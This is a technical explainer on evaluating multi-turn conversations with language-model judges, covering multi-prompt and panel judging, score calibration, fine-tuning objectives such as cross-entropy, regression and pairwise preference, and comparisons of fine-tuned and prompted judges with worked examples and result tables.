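Every window could include a list of the user's requirements. The judge would then see "no nuts" alongside the almonds, if the list is correct and is updated when the guest cancels. The combining rule would also have to let one serious fault outweigh several good windows.

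*MELISSA*, a framework presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, also splits conversations into segments, but does so hierarchically, to catch differences in quality that a single overall score misses. For example, when an AI system conducts an interview, an overall score might miss a muddled technical question that follows a strong opening. This works well for faults that lie within one segment.

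*Amulet* gives the judge the whole conversation but splits the analysis into parts. Ramnath and colleagues wrote one prompt that has GPT-4o label the dialogue acts in every turn before it chooses between two possible last replies. Another prompt has it decide which reply better satisfies each of the twelve maxims. Labeling dialogue acts could help the judge notice evidence it would otherwise miss, because it has to work out what the user is doing. Comparing the replies on each maxim could help it weigh the evidence better, because it has to consider qualities other than style.

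The team ran each prompt twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the preferred reply both times. The strongest version that used only GPT-4o started with the dialogue-act prompt. If that prompt's two verdicts disagreed, it used the maxim prompt, and if those verdicts also disagreed, it used an ordinary prompt that asked for an explanation.

The last two columns of the table show the results recalculated with half credit for split decisions, which is what a coin toss would earn on average.

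| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Dialogue acts | Three prompts in sequence | Dialogue acts, half credit for splits | Three prompts, half credit for splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test | 55.9% | 59.8% | 64.1% | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, training | 57.8% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Nectar | 75.9% | 76.9% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| WildFeedback | 75.0% | 73.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 83.1% |

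The sequence of three prompts beats the dialogue-act prompt by an average of about 5 points on the team's measure, but by only 0.6 points if split decisions get half credit. The extra prompts mostly turned split decisions into definite ones, and many of those were wrong. On the Anthropic test set, the share of correct verdicts rose by 4.3 points and the share of wrong ones by 6.6. Some of the splits were probably reasonable, since the team found a notable number of pairs in which both replies were equally plausible.

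The dialogue-act prompt on its own beat the ordinary prompt by 1 to 4 points on three of the four datasets. In a second run on the Anthropic test set, its accuracy changed by nearly 2 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. All of these results are for choosing the last reply in a long conversation. Labelling dialogue acts might help more with judging a whole conversation, where the judge has to follow the user's goal throughout, but the study doesn't test that.

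### Several judges at once

*Amulet*'s three prompts all use the same model, which may have the same blind spots each time. A panel of different models has a better chance of cancelling out errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

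The judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* were closer to the second case, or else nearly always right. Across 77,481 decisions, any two of the three agreed 94.1% of the time on average, so a vote would have had few disagreements to settle. Qwen 3.6 scores models 3 to 4 points higher than the other two judges do. The benchmark reports the average of the three judges' scores, which reduces that excess to about a third. A panel can also limit the effect of a judge favouring models from its own family, although the team found almost no such favouritism (0.4 points, not statistically significant).

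Averaging judges' scores can't show which judge has the right standard. When two judges marked the same diagnoses in *MedUPS*, DeepSeek's model accepted 67.2% and GPT-5.6 accepted 58.0%. Without human labels, there is no reason to think the average, 62.6%, is the correct rate. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as the DSTC12 judges' preference for Mistral's model.

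### Correcting the scores

When a judge ranks conversations well but uses the scale differently from people, one can leave the judge alone and convert its scores. Züfle and colleagues do this with an affine function, which multiplies each score *c* by one number and adds another:

$$t(c) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 c$$

To find the two numbers, a developer runs the judge on 32 anchor conversations from CANDOR that already have human scores. The recommended method gives the judge's scores the same mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* as the human ones, where *h* stands for human and *m* for the model:

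$$\theta_1 = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \theta_0 = \mu_h - \theta_1 \mu_m$$

The human scores for the anchors have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. Suppose a harsh judge's scores, converted to the same 0–1 range, have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then *θ*₁ is about 0.63 and *θ*₀ about 0.47. The correction raises a score of 0.4 to 0.72 and a score of 0.8 to 0.97.

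The second conversation is still ahead, as it must be. For any two scores *a* and *b*,

$$t(a) - t(b) = \theta_1 (a - b)$$

and *θ*₁ is positive because it is the ratio of two standard deviations. The difference between two conversations can grow or shrink, but it never changes sign, so the ranking, the rank correlation and the pairwise accuracy all stay the same. Calibration repairs the use of the scale and leaves discrimination untouched.

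Estimating a mean and standard deviation doesn't take many labels. The team measured success by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the judge's scores would have to move to have the same distribution as the human scores. On other CANDOR conversations, matching the mean and standard deviation cut this distance from about 0.69 to 0.49 with 8 well-chosen anchors, 0.48 with 32 and 0.46 with 128. Using 32 half-hour conversations as few-shot examples would add around 250,000 tokens to every prompt, whereas the judge reads each conversation only once when they are used as anchors.

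The same two numbers also brought the judges' scores closer together on the flight calls, which weren't used in the fitting. For overall success, the average distance between two judges' scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But this doesn't mean that the scores became more accurate. People had only compared these calls in pairs, not scored them, so there was no human scale to check against. Judges that scored at random would pass the same test if their scores had the same mean and spread.

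To see how much calibration can recover, it helps to split a judge's average squared error into three parts, where *r* is the correlation between its scores and the human ones:

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_m - \mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h(1 - r)$$

The first part comes from scoring too harshly or leniently overall, and the second from spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly. Calibration removes both, but it doesn't remove the third part, which comes from ranking conversations in the wrong order.

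On CANDOR, the error that remains after calibration is large. Qwen3.5's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.28. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the model's typical error after calibration is about 0.11, while giving every conversation the average human score would produce a typical error of only 0.094. In general, a judge calibrated this way does worse than that constant guess unless its correlation is above 0.5. A correction that minimises the squared error would reduce the typical error to 0.090, but only by moving all the scores so close to the average that they are of little use.

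*MELISSA* is much more encouraging. On 100 expert-annotated technical interviews, bias correction alone cut the error by more than half, without fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if the judges mainly scored the interviews on the wrong scale but mainly ranked the CANDOR conversations in the wrong order. Expert judgements of a technical interview may well be easier to predict than how much two strangers enjoyed their chat.

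*MELISSA* concludes that language models have trouble with the scale, not with telling good from bad. Halving the error isn't enough to show that. Suppose a judge is 2 points too lenient and also makes random errors of about 1 point. Correcting the leniency reduces its typical error from √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 points to 1 point, or by 55%. Its correlation with people's scores could still be low or high, depending on how much the interviews vary in quality, so a developer also needs to check whether the judge ranks interviews as people do.

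*MELISSA* also found that GPT-4o-mini with the correction beat the more expensive Claude 3.5 without it, though a corrected Claude might have done better still. An optional audit step, which re-examined the evaluations, had mixed results. When the scores were already well calibrated, it often made unnecessary changes that lowered their accuracy.

A correction can change a judge's ranking only if it uses more than the overall score. If the judge rates several qualities separately, a weight for each can be fitted to human verdicts, so that a failed request counts for more than a charming tone. This could fix a judge whose separate ratings are accurate but badly weighted in the overall score. Fitting these weights takes more human labels than fitting a two-number correction, and the result is a small trained model on top of the prompted one.

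## How is a judge model fine-tuned on labelled dialogues?

Fine-tuning usually adjusts the numbers inside the model that turn a transcript into a verdict, whereas weights fitted to a prompted judge's separate ratings only change how those ratings add up. For example, suppose people gave the nine-turn dinner conversation with the almond biscuits a 1 out of 5.

### One dialogue, one training step

The developer splits the example into a prompt and a target. The prompt contains the instructions, often with a rubric, and the transcript with each speaker marked. The target is what the judge should write, in this case just "1". The judge should later receive conversations in the same format it was trained on.

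An annotator's label can differ from the score that the rubric's wording suggests. In a rubric that Jia and colleagues wrote for their prompts, a 4 means that most turns succeeded or moved the user closer to the goal. The dinner conversation fits that description fairly well, so a judge that follows the wording might give it a 4. Training on the labels moves the judge towards the scores that annotators gave. If many labels show the same pattern, the judge can learn a rule that nobody wrote down, such as that one dangerous reply outweighs eight good ones.

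A language model normally learns by predicting every token of a text from the tokens before it. A judge only needs to learn the verdict, so the developer excludes the prompt from the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The model still takes the whole transcript as input but isn't penalised for failing to predict it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), including the prompt in the loss wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts. The problem is worse for judges because their prompts are so long. With a 7,000-token transcript and a one-token verdict, nearly all of the loss would come from predicting the transcript.

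Some researchers would give the prompt a little weight. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that ignoring the prompt can leave a model worse at understanding new ones. But in this example, even with a weight of 0.01 on each token, the transcript's total weight would be 70 times the verdict's.

Developers can also easily hide the wrong tokens from the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that TRL, a widely used training library, counts only the target in the loss by default when the data comes as prompts and completions. TRL also has a setting that counts every assistant message. If a developer stores the transcript as real chat turns and switches that setting on, the judge learns to write the assistant's replies. Quoting the transcript inside the prompt avoids this.

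The usual loss is cross-entropy, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* defines as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target tokens. If the target is one token, the sum has one term. Suppose the untrained judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. If the correct rating is 1, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. If the judge had given that rating a probability of 0.60, the loss would be 0.5.

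A procedure called backpropagation then works out how the loss would change if each trainable weight *w* rose slightly. In the simplest version of training, every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate *η* keeps the steps small, because a large step that corrected the judge's verdict on this conversation could make its verdicts on others worse. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a batch of examples, often 32. After one step, the judge's probability of giving the dinner conversation a 1 might rise from 0.05 to 0.06. Training repeats this for hundreds or thousands of batches.

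### Training a small addition to the weights

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory because the computer must store a gradient and other running figures for each one. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this requires roughly ten times the hardware needed to run the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *U* and *V*, multiplied by a constant *γ*:

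$$W' = W + \gamma UV$$

(The literature calls the thin matrices *B* and *A*, which would be confusing here.) A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If *U* has 16 columns and *V* has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The rank, here 16, limits how many independent changes the addition can make. *U* starts as all zeros, so the judge initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, a developer can permanently add *γUV* to *W*, so the judge runs as fast as the original model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of 3.

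Whether this saving reduces quality depends mostly on how much there is to learn. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as training all the weights in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Ratings are unlikely to exceed that capacity. A rating from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, so the ratings for 10,000 dialogues carry at most about 23,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. Having enough capacity to store the ratings doesn't guarantee that the judge will learn good judgement from them.

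Where the additions go also matters. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and the MLP layers after them process each token separately. Adapting only the attention layers did worse than adapting only the MLP layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights. A judge might be an exception, because attention connects the nut allergy in turn 1 to the almonds in turn 9. The experiments covered instruction following and reasoning, not judging, so adapting all the layers is the safer choice.

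*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. A judge trained with LoRA and one trained with full fine-tuning may therefore behave differently on other conversations, even if they do equally well on one test.

### Three training objectives

**Cross-entropy** needs a rating or class for each dialogue. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the label, the loss is

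$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the data also includes a written rationale *s*, the judge can learn to explain itself before giving the verdict:

$$L = -\log p(s \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, s)$$

With a 200-token rationale and a one-token rating, 200 of the 201 loss terms are about the wording of the explanation. The rationales also tend to come from a stronger model, whereas in use the judge must base its rating on its own rationale. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) dealt with this mismatch by training twice. They trained a judge on GPT-4's rationales and had it write new ones for the same examples. They then discarded its ratings, paired its rationales with the original labels, and trained a fresh copy of the model on those pairs. Without the second round, the average correlation with the reference scores was 0.094 lower.

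Cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how far a wrong rating is from the correct one. Suppose the human rating is 1 and two judges each give it a probability of 0.4. The first judge puts the remaining 0.6 on a rating of 2, and the second puts it on a 5. Both have a loss of 0.92, although the second judge is much further from the human rating.

**Regression** avoids this by penalising the distance. It needs a numerical score for each dialogue. The model condenses the transcript into a list of numbers *h*, called an embedding, and a scoring layer with weights *w* and a constant *b* turns this list into one number:

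$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b, \qquad L = (\hat{y} - y)^2$$

If the dinner conversation is labelled 1 and the judge gives it 3.7, the squared-error loss is (3.7 − 1)² = 7.29. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the scoring layer alone or the model below it as well.

The same loss works without a scoring layer if *ŷ* is the probability-weighted average of the ratings. The two judges from the previous example have averages of 1.6 and 3.4, so their losses are 0.36 and 5.76. Chiang and colleagues trained the same small model on the same scores, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error. Without rationales, its average correlation with the reference scores was 0.49 with cross-entropy and 0.62 with squared error. Some of that gain may come from using the weighted average, because the judge trained with cross-entropy gave its most likely rating instead. Most of the test data also consisted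 of single replies rather than whole conversations.

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own rationales, and training makes those that lead to a score near the label more likely. An ordinary reward for exact matches, by contrast, would treat a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the label is 5. The paper also proves that the predictor with the lowest possible squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the labels, but this doesn't guarantee that every reduction in a real judge's error improves its correlation.

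A drawback of squared error is that the best prediction is the average label, which may be a score no annotator chose. If half of the annotators give the dinner conversation a 5 because the host was delighted and half give it a 1 because of the nuts, the best prediction is 3. A judge trained with cross-entropy on the same labels would learn to put half of the probability on 1 and half on 5.

**Pairwise preference learning** only needs to know which of two conversations is better. The judge scores each one separately, and the loss depends on the difference between the better one's score and the worse one's:

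$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula for chess ratings. In the first dinner example, assistant A served the nut tart and B the baked pears. If the judge scores A's conversation 0.4 and B's 1.2, the model gives B a 69% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.37. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probability and the loss unchanged, so the scores rank conversations but have no fixed scale. To get ratings from 1 to 5, the developer has to convert the scores using some human ratings.

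| Objective | Label needed | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the label | A rating or class | A rating or class, with a probability for each option |
| Cross-entropy on rationale and label | A written explanation plus a rating or class | An explanation, then a verdict |
| Regression | A numerical score | A number on the scale of the labels |
| Pairwise preference learning | Which of two conversations is better | A number that is only meaningful compared with others |

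### MTDEval: learning from five judges that disagree

The preference loss assumes that each pair has one known winner. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five prompted models vote on each pair, and the models didn't always agree. The judge they trained, MTDEval, learns from all the votes and simultaneously estimates each model's reliability.

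The training set has about 11,000 pairs of everyday conversations of 2 to 10 turns. Both conversations in a pair have the same user messages but different replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each voted for A, B or "Fair" (a tie). To guard against position bias, the team swapped the order of the conversations and kept only pairs on which all five models gave consistent answers.

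MTDEval uses a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already trained as a reward model to turn a conversation into an embedding. A small network then turns the embedding into a score. Training adjusts only this network and two reliability figures for each of the five voters.

The scores become probabilities through a model of preferences by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the quality of a conversation as uncertain, with a normal distribution around the score *f* and a standard deviation of *σ*. The difference between two such qualities has a standard deviation of √2*σ*, so the probability that B is better is

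$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{f(B) - f(A)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With scores of 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B and a *σ* of 1, this is Φ(0.57) = 0.71, close to the 0.69 from the Bradley–Terry model.

Each voter *j* has a hit rate *α*, the probability that it votes B when B really is better, and a rejection rate *β*, the probability that it votes A when A really is better. Nobody tells the model which conversation is better, so it considers both possibilities. The likelihood of a set of votes is

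$$\ell = P \prod_j \Pr(\text{vote}_j \mid B \text{ better}) + (1 - P) \prod_j \Pr(\text{vote}_j \mid A \text{ better})$$

Suppose one voter has a hit rate of 0.9 and a rejection rate of 0.8 and votes B. Another has 0.6 for both and votes A.

| | If B is better | If A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the scores | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| The better voter chooses B | 0.9 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| The weaker voter chooses A | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
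| Product | 0.257 | 0.034 |

The likelihood is 0.257 + 0.034 = 0.291, and the loss is −ln 0.291 = 1.23. Given the votes, the probability that B is better is 0.257 / 0.291 = 0.88. The votes are tied 1–1, but the more reliable voter's vote counts for more. Training can lower the loss by widening the gap between the scores. If B's score rises to 1.5, the loss falls to 1.18.

Adding a voter whose two rates are both 0.5 halves both products, to 0.129 and 0.017, whichever way it votes, so B's chance of being better stays at 0.88. The loss rises by ln 2 for any pair of scores, so the vote has no influence on the scoring layer. The same is true of any voter whose two rates add up to 1, such as one that always picks the second conversation, which has a hit rate of 1 and a rejection rate of 0.

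The team set all the rates to 0.5 at the start. At that value the votes carry no information, so the first training step can change only the rates, not the scoring layer. The likelihood is also exactly the same if every score changes sign and the voters are usually wrong instead of usually right, so the formula alone can't rule out a judge that ranks everything in reverse. MTDEval did not end up reversed, and anyone who repeats the method could guard against this by checking a few human-labelled pairs or starting the rates slightly above 0.5.

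A more serious weakness is that the method assumes voters make independent errors. If five voters with rates of 0.8 all choose B, the odds in favour of B rise by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. If they all chose B because of a shared bias towards cheerful replies, the factor should be little more than 4, the figure for a single vote. The method would then treat the shared bias as strong evidence and train MTDEval to reproduce it. It would also count a voter as unreliable for being right when the others are wrong.

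Training on all five voters worked better than training on any one of them. But the team didn't compare the method with a simple majority vote, so we don't know how much the reliability estimates contribute.

Once trained, MTDEval no longer needs the five voters. It processes a conversation once and returns a score, which the team rescales to between 0 and 1. To compare two conversations, it scores each one and counts them as tied if the scores differ by less than 0.01. The threshold is necessary because training excluded the "Fair" votes, about a fifth of the total. MTDEval took 0.10 seconds on average to score a conversation, compared with 0.41 for a prompted Llama 3 8B, which has to generate its answer as text.

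### LongRM: label the short version, train on the long one

MTDEval's training allowed at most 8,192 tokens, slightly more than half an hour of conversation. Much longer texts are difficult to label, because a model that can't keep track of a long text can't label it reliably. Tang and colleagues worked around this problem for *LongRM*, their family of judges for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Weaker models first answered questions about a long text, giving replies of varying quality. The team then kept only the passages relevant to the answer and removed the rest. A strong model received those passages, the question, a reference answer and the reply, and wrote an analysis and a score. Finally, the team put the removed passages back, so the judge in training sees the full text but must reach the verdict that the strong model reached on the short version.

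The strong model also had a rubric describing six levels from 0 to 10. The team usually left these descriptions out of the judge's training prompt, so the judge had to learn the meaning of each score from the examples.

In the dinner conversation, the strong model would see only turn 1, with the allergy, and turn 9, with the almond biscuits. It would easily give a 1. The judge would then have to find the conflict in the complete transcript, with the soup, the roast, the wine and the rest restored between those two turns.

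This is harder to do with conversations than with documents. A question about a document usually makes clear which passage is relevant, but deciding which turns of a conversation matter can take most of the effort. If the allergic guest cancels in turn 6 and that turn is removed, the label is wrong. The method is also better suited to detecting a single serious fault than to judging an overall impression built up over thirty turns. *LongRM*'s training data was mostly about documents.

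The team fine-tuned all the weights with cross-entropy on a mix of the long examples and ordinary short ones, so that the judge could still assess short replies. Simply training an existing judge on longer inputs had improved its results on long texts but made it considerably worse on short ones.

A second round of training targets judges that argue for one reply and then choose the other. Several strong models score each reply separately and explain their scores. The judgement with the most agreement among them becomes the preferred example, and those with the least agreement become the rejected ones. Training then makes the preferred judgement *J*⁺ more likely than the *V* rejected judgements *J*⁻. In simplified notation, with |*J*| as the length of a judgement in tokens, the loss is

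$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(k d - m)}\right), \qquad d = \frac{\log p(J^+)}{|J^+|} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \frac{\log p(J^-_i)}{|J^-_i|}$$

Dividing by the length stops long explanations from losing just because they contain more tokens. The constant *k* sets how strongly the difference counts, and *m* is a margin that the preferred judgement has to clear. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the preferred judgement and −1.2 for the two rejected ones. With *k* = 2.5 and *m* = 0.5, the loss is 0.47, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. (These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives them the other way round.)

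The rejected judgements only approximate the inconsistent ones the team wanted. A judgement that few models give may have an explanation that fits its score and still be used as an example of inconsistency. This round may therefore teach the judge to give the majority verdict as much as to match its verdicts to its explanations.

### What training can change that a prompt can't easily

The best-supported effect of fine-tuning is on how the judge uses the rating scale. Before fine-tuning, Falcon-40B, one of the models Jia and colleagues tested, gave nearly all of Amazon's dialogues the same label, when the options were "defect" and "non-defect". After fine-tuning, it used both. This evidence comes directly from whole dialogues, but correcting a prompted judge's scores can sometimes do the same with far fewer labels. Jia and colleagues also suspect that the mix of scores in the training data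 matters, so that a judge might learn to avoid ratings it has rarely seen. This is an inference, because the two training sets they compared differed in size as well as in their mix of scores.

Training can also change **how much each fault counts**. A developer can set these weights by hand. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.30, adaptability 0.10, and consistency, relevance and efficiency 0.20 each. In *RankJudge*, by Tang and colleagues, the judges' prompt says that flaws such as evasion count as much as factual mistakes. But fixed weights can give a conversation a high score despite a serious fault. With the *ToolTurns* weights, a conversation that gets 0 for correctness and full marks for everything else still scores 0.70. A trained scoring layer with more than one level can learn from people's verdicts that a single serious fault should fail a conversation,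 without the developer knowing that rule in advance.

MTDEval shows that reweighting alone can help. In all four sets of comparisons in the paper, it ordered more pairs correctly than the reward model it was built on. The embedding model was frozen, so the improvement must come from how the new scoring layer uses the embeddings. A change of scale can't explain it, since that would have left the order the same. But nobody tested which faults gained or lost weight, so it is an inference that such a judge learns to treat a nut allergy as more important than a charming tone.

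The idea that training changes **which evidence the judge attends to** is also still an inference. *LongRM* found that existing models paid too little attention to relevant passages and too much to irrelevant ones, but it didn't repeat this analysis after training. The trained models were more accurate on long texts, though some of the gain could come from learning the required answer format. MTDEval's training can't change what its underlying model attends to, because that model is frozen. If the frozen model doesn't detect that almonds conflict with the allergy, no scoring layer can recover the information. A direct test would be to have a judge identify the flawed turn in long conversations before and after fine-tuning.

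## How much better are fine-tuned judges than prompted ones?

Reported gains in correlation range from a few hundredths to more than 0.6, partly because researchers make three different comparisons. Comparing a model with itself before training shows what the training added. Comparing a small trained judge with a large prompted judge shows which one a developer should use. Comparing judges trained on whole dialogues with judges trained on single replies shows whether the kind of label matters. A judge can do well in one comparison and badly in another.

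### The same model before and after training

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on ratings of Amazon's internal dialogues, using a smaller and a larger training set. The table shows each model's rank correlation with human ratings.

| Model | Untrained | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama-7B | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
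| Llama-13B | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

With the larger training set, all four models end up between 0.61 and 0.64, and the biggest model comes last. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on how badly the model did before. (The two 7B models have identical results on all six of the paper's measures after this training, so one row may be a copying error.)

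Alpaca is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to follow instructions in general. That training alone raised the score from 0.00 to 0.47, and the dialogue ratings added another 0.17, bringing it to 0.64. The 0.17 gain is a better estimate of the ratings' value than Llama's gain of 0.64, because nobody would choose a judge that can't follow instructions. Even Alpaca is a weak baseline by current standards, and Jia's team tested no GPT or Claude model.

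Some other measures fell after training. Alpaca's recall, the share of defective dialogues it caught, dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. Llama-7B's dropped from 1.00 to 0.58, but only because the untrained model had labelled every dialogue defective, which gave it an F1 of 0.80, higher than any trained judge's. When the trained judges labelled a dialogue defective, they were right at least 92% of the time, but they missed 38–48% of the defective dialogues. A developer could probably catch more by moving the cut-off between defective and sound, but would also get more false alarms.

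The paper also reports F1-micro, which fell from 0.69 to 0.33 for Alpaca with the larger training set. This column is hard to trust, so the correlations are safer evidence. With two classes, F1-micro equals the share of correct verdicts. Untrained Llama-7B labeled every dialogue defective, and 67% of them were, so it should have scored 0.67, but the table gives 0.33.

Fine-tuning adds less when the model is newer and the prompt is better. *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) used about 13,000 conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot, each rated from 1 to 5 by the user. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5 7B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.21 with the users' ratings. Fine-tuning the model on roughly 7,000 of the conversations raised this to 0.26. On another 1,300 conversations that the team held back until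 the end, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.26.

The prompt in this study already contained some of the information in the labels, because the team had analysed 30 conversations at each rating level and used them to write a description of each score. Even so, the prompted judge mostly gave 2s and 3s and never gave a 5.

Panel of Experts, a much smaller and older model, did better than the fine-tuned Qwen. It builds on the 2019 language model RoBERTa and can read only 512 tokens at a time. It scored each of the chatbot's replies with up to five earlier messages as context, and the team averaged the scores. Its correlation rose from −0.05 before fine-tuning to 0.31 afterwards, so again the model with the lowest initial correlation improved the most. Conforto-López's team suspects that its original training data resembled the chatbot's style more closely than Qwen's did. Reading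 the whole conversation at once gave Qwen no advantage in predicting these ratings.

The best results came from combining judges. The team added the conversation's length and six signs of trouble or interest, such as whether the user was angry or had to correct the chatbot. With these features, the small model's correlation rose to 0.34. Adding the fine-tuned Qwen's ratings as well brought it to 0.35, not a significant improvement. Each label comes from a single user, and users may rate similar conversations very differently, so we can't tell how far 0.35 is from the best possible result.

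### Learning to judge or learning to answer

Badly formatted answers get no credit, so training can raise a judge's score just by teaching it the answer format. This matters most for *LongRM*, where Qwen3 8B averaged 31.3 before training, below the 37.5 that random choice would score. Two rounds of training raised its average to 43.9, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9.

Qwen3 gained 12.6 points, but the first 6.2 only brought it up to the level of guessing. The other 6.4 may not reflect better judgement either. On a set of paired replies of varying lengths, its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 62.1%. The table shows two ways it could have started at 38.4%, and what its accuracy would be in each case if every answer became usable but its judgement stayed the same.

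| | Usable answers before training | Correct among the usable ones | Accuracy if all were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a format problem | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| Mostly a judgement problem | 75% | 51% | 51% |

In the first case, fixing the format alone would do slightly better than the training did. In the second, about 11 points of the improvement would come from better judgement. We would need to know the share of unusable answers to tell which case is closer to the truth.

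Tang and colleagues also trained two reward models on their long-text data. These models output a number, so they can't get the format wrong, and they gained only about 2 points. The researchers suggest that the reward models were already accurate and that the training set was small for such models. But we would also expect a small gain if the other models had mainly learned to answer in the right format. The benchmark contains no conversations to judge, so all of these results are only indirect evidence about judging conversations.

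*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how format affects the judging of real conversations. Experts rated 700 sessions from Alibaba users on a scale of 1 to 5. The team tested several judges built on the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. One, M-Prometheus, is a general-purpose judge that its developers had fine-tuned to write feedback and then a score.

| Judge using Qwen2.5 14B | Krippendorff's alpha | Pearson correlation |
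|---|---|---|
| Prompted, reasons before the score | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| M-Prometheus, feedback before the score | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Prompted, score only | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Scoring layer trained on these sessions | 0.69 | 0.70 |

M-Prometheus had twice the alpha of the untrained model when both reasoned before scoring, but the untrained model did better than M-Prometheus when it wrote only a score. Someone who compared only the first two rows would credit fine-tuning with an improvement that a shorter prompt can provide. The Pearson correlation, which ignores differences in scale, rose by only 0.05 between those rows, so M-Prometheus's gain came mostly from using the scale better. M-Prometheus was not trained on sessions like these, and its training data was mainly English, so its result is weak evidence of how much training on suitable labels can help.

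The last row shows the results of scoring sessions from the model's internal states. Sun's team gave the model each session twice, once followed by the rating 5 and once by the rating 1. They subtracted the model's internal state in the second case from its state in the first, and fitted a small regression to turn the difference into a score, leaving the language model unchanged. The regression beat the best prompt on both measures, so it improved the ranking of sessions as well as the scale of the scores.

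With the newer Qwen3 14B, the trained layer raised alpha from 0.62 to 0.80 when the training data was rebalanced so that middling ratings didn't dominate. Without rebalancing, alpha was 0.62, the same as the prompted model's, although the Pearson correlation was still higher than the prompted model's (0.69 against 0.62). A developer who trains a judge on an ordinary sample, where most sessions are average, may get little of the benefit.

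Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following the requested answer format. *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found this in open models fine-tuned to classify AI tutors' replies, when the models reasoned before answering.

### Training on dialogues or on single replies

MTDEval, the judge that learned from five prompted models, allows a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of training. Tang and colleagues compared it with other judges, including ArmoRM, the reward model underneath its scoring layer. The table's first three columns of figures show rank correlations with the reference ratings, and the last shows average accuracy on four sets of pairs, excluding ties.

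| Judge | Daily-MTD | xDial-IEval | MT-Bench | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval 8B, trained on dialogues | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 85.3% |
| ArmoRM 8B, trained on replies | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 77.6% |
| Prometheus-2 7B, trained mainly on replies | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 85.4% |
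| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 85.7% |

Daily-MTD is the team's own collection of 600 everyday conversations of 2 to 10 turns, which five language researchers rated. MTDEval's correlation there is 0.15 higher than ArmoRM's. MTDEval also does better on the other two collections.

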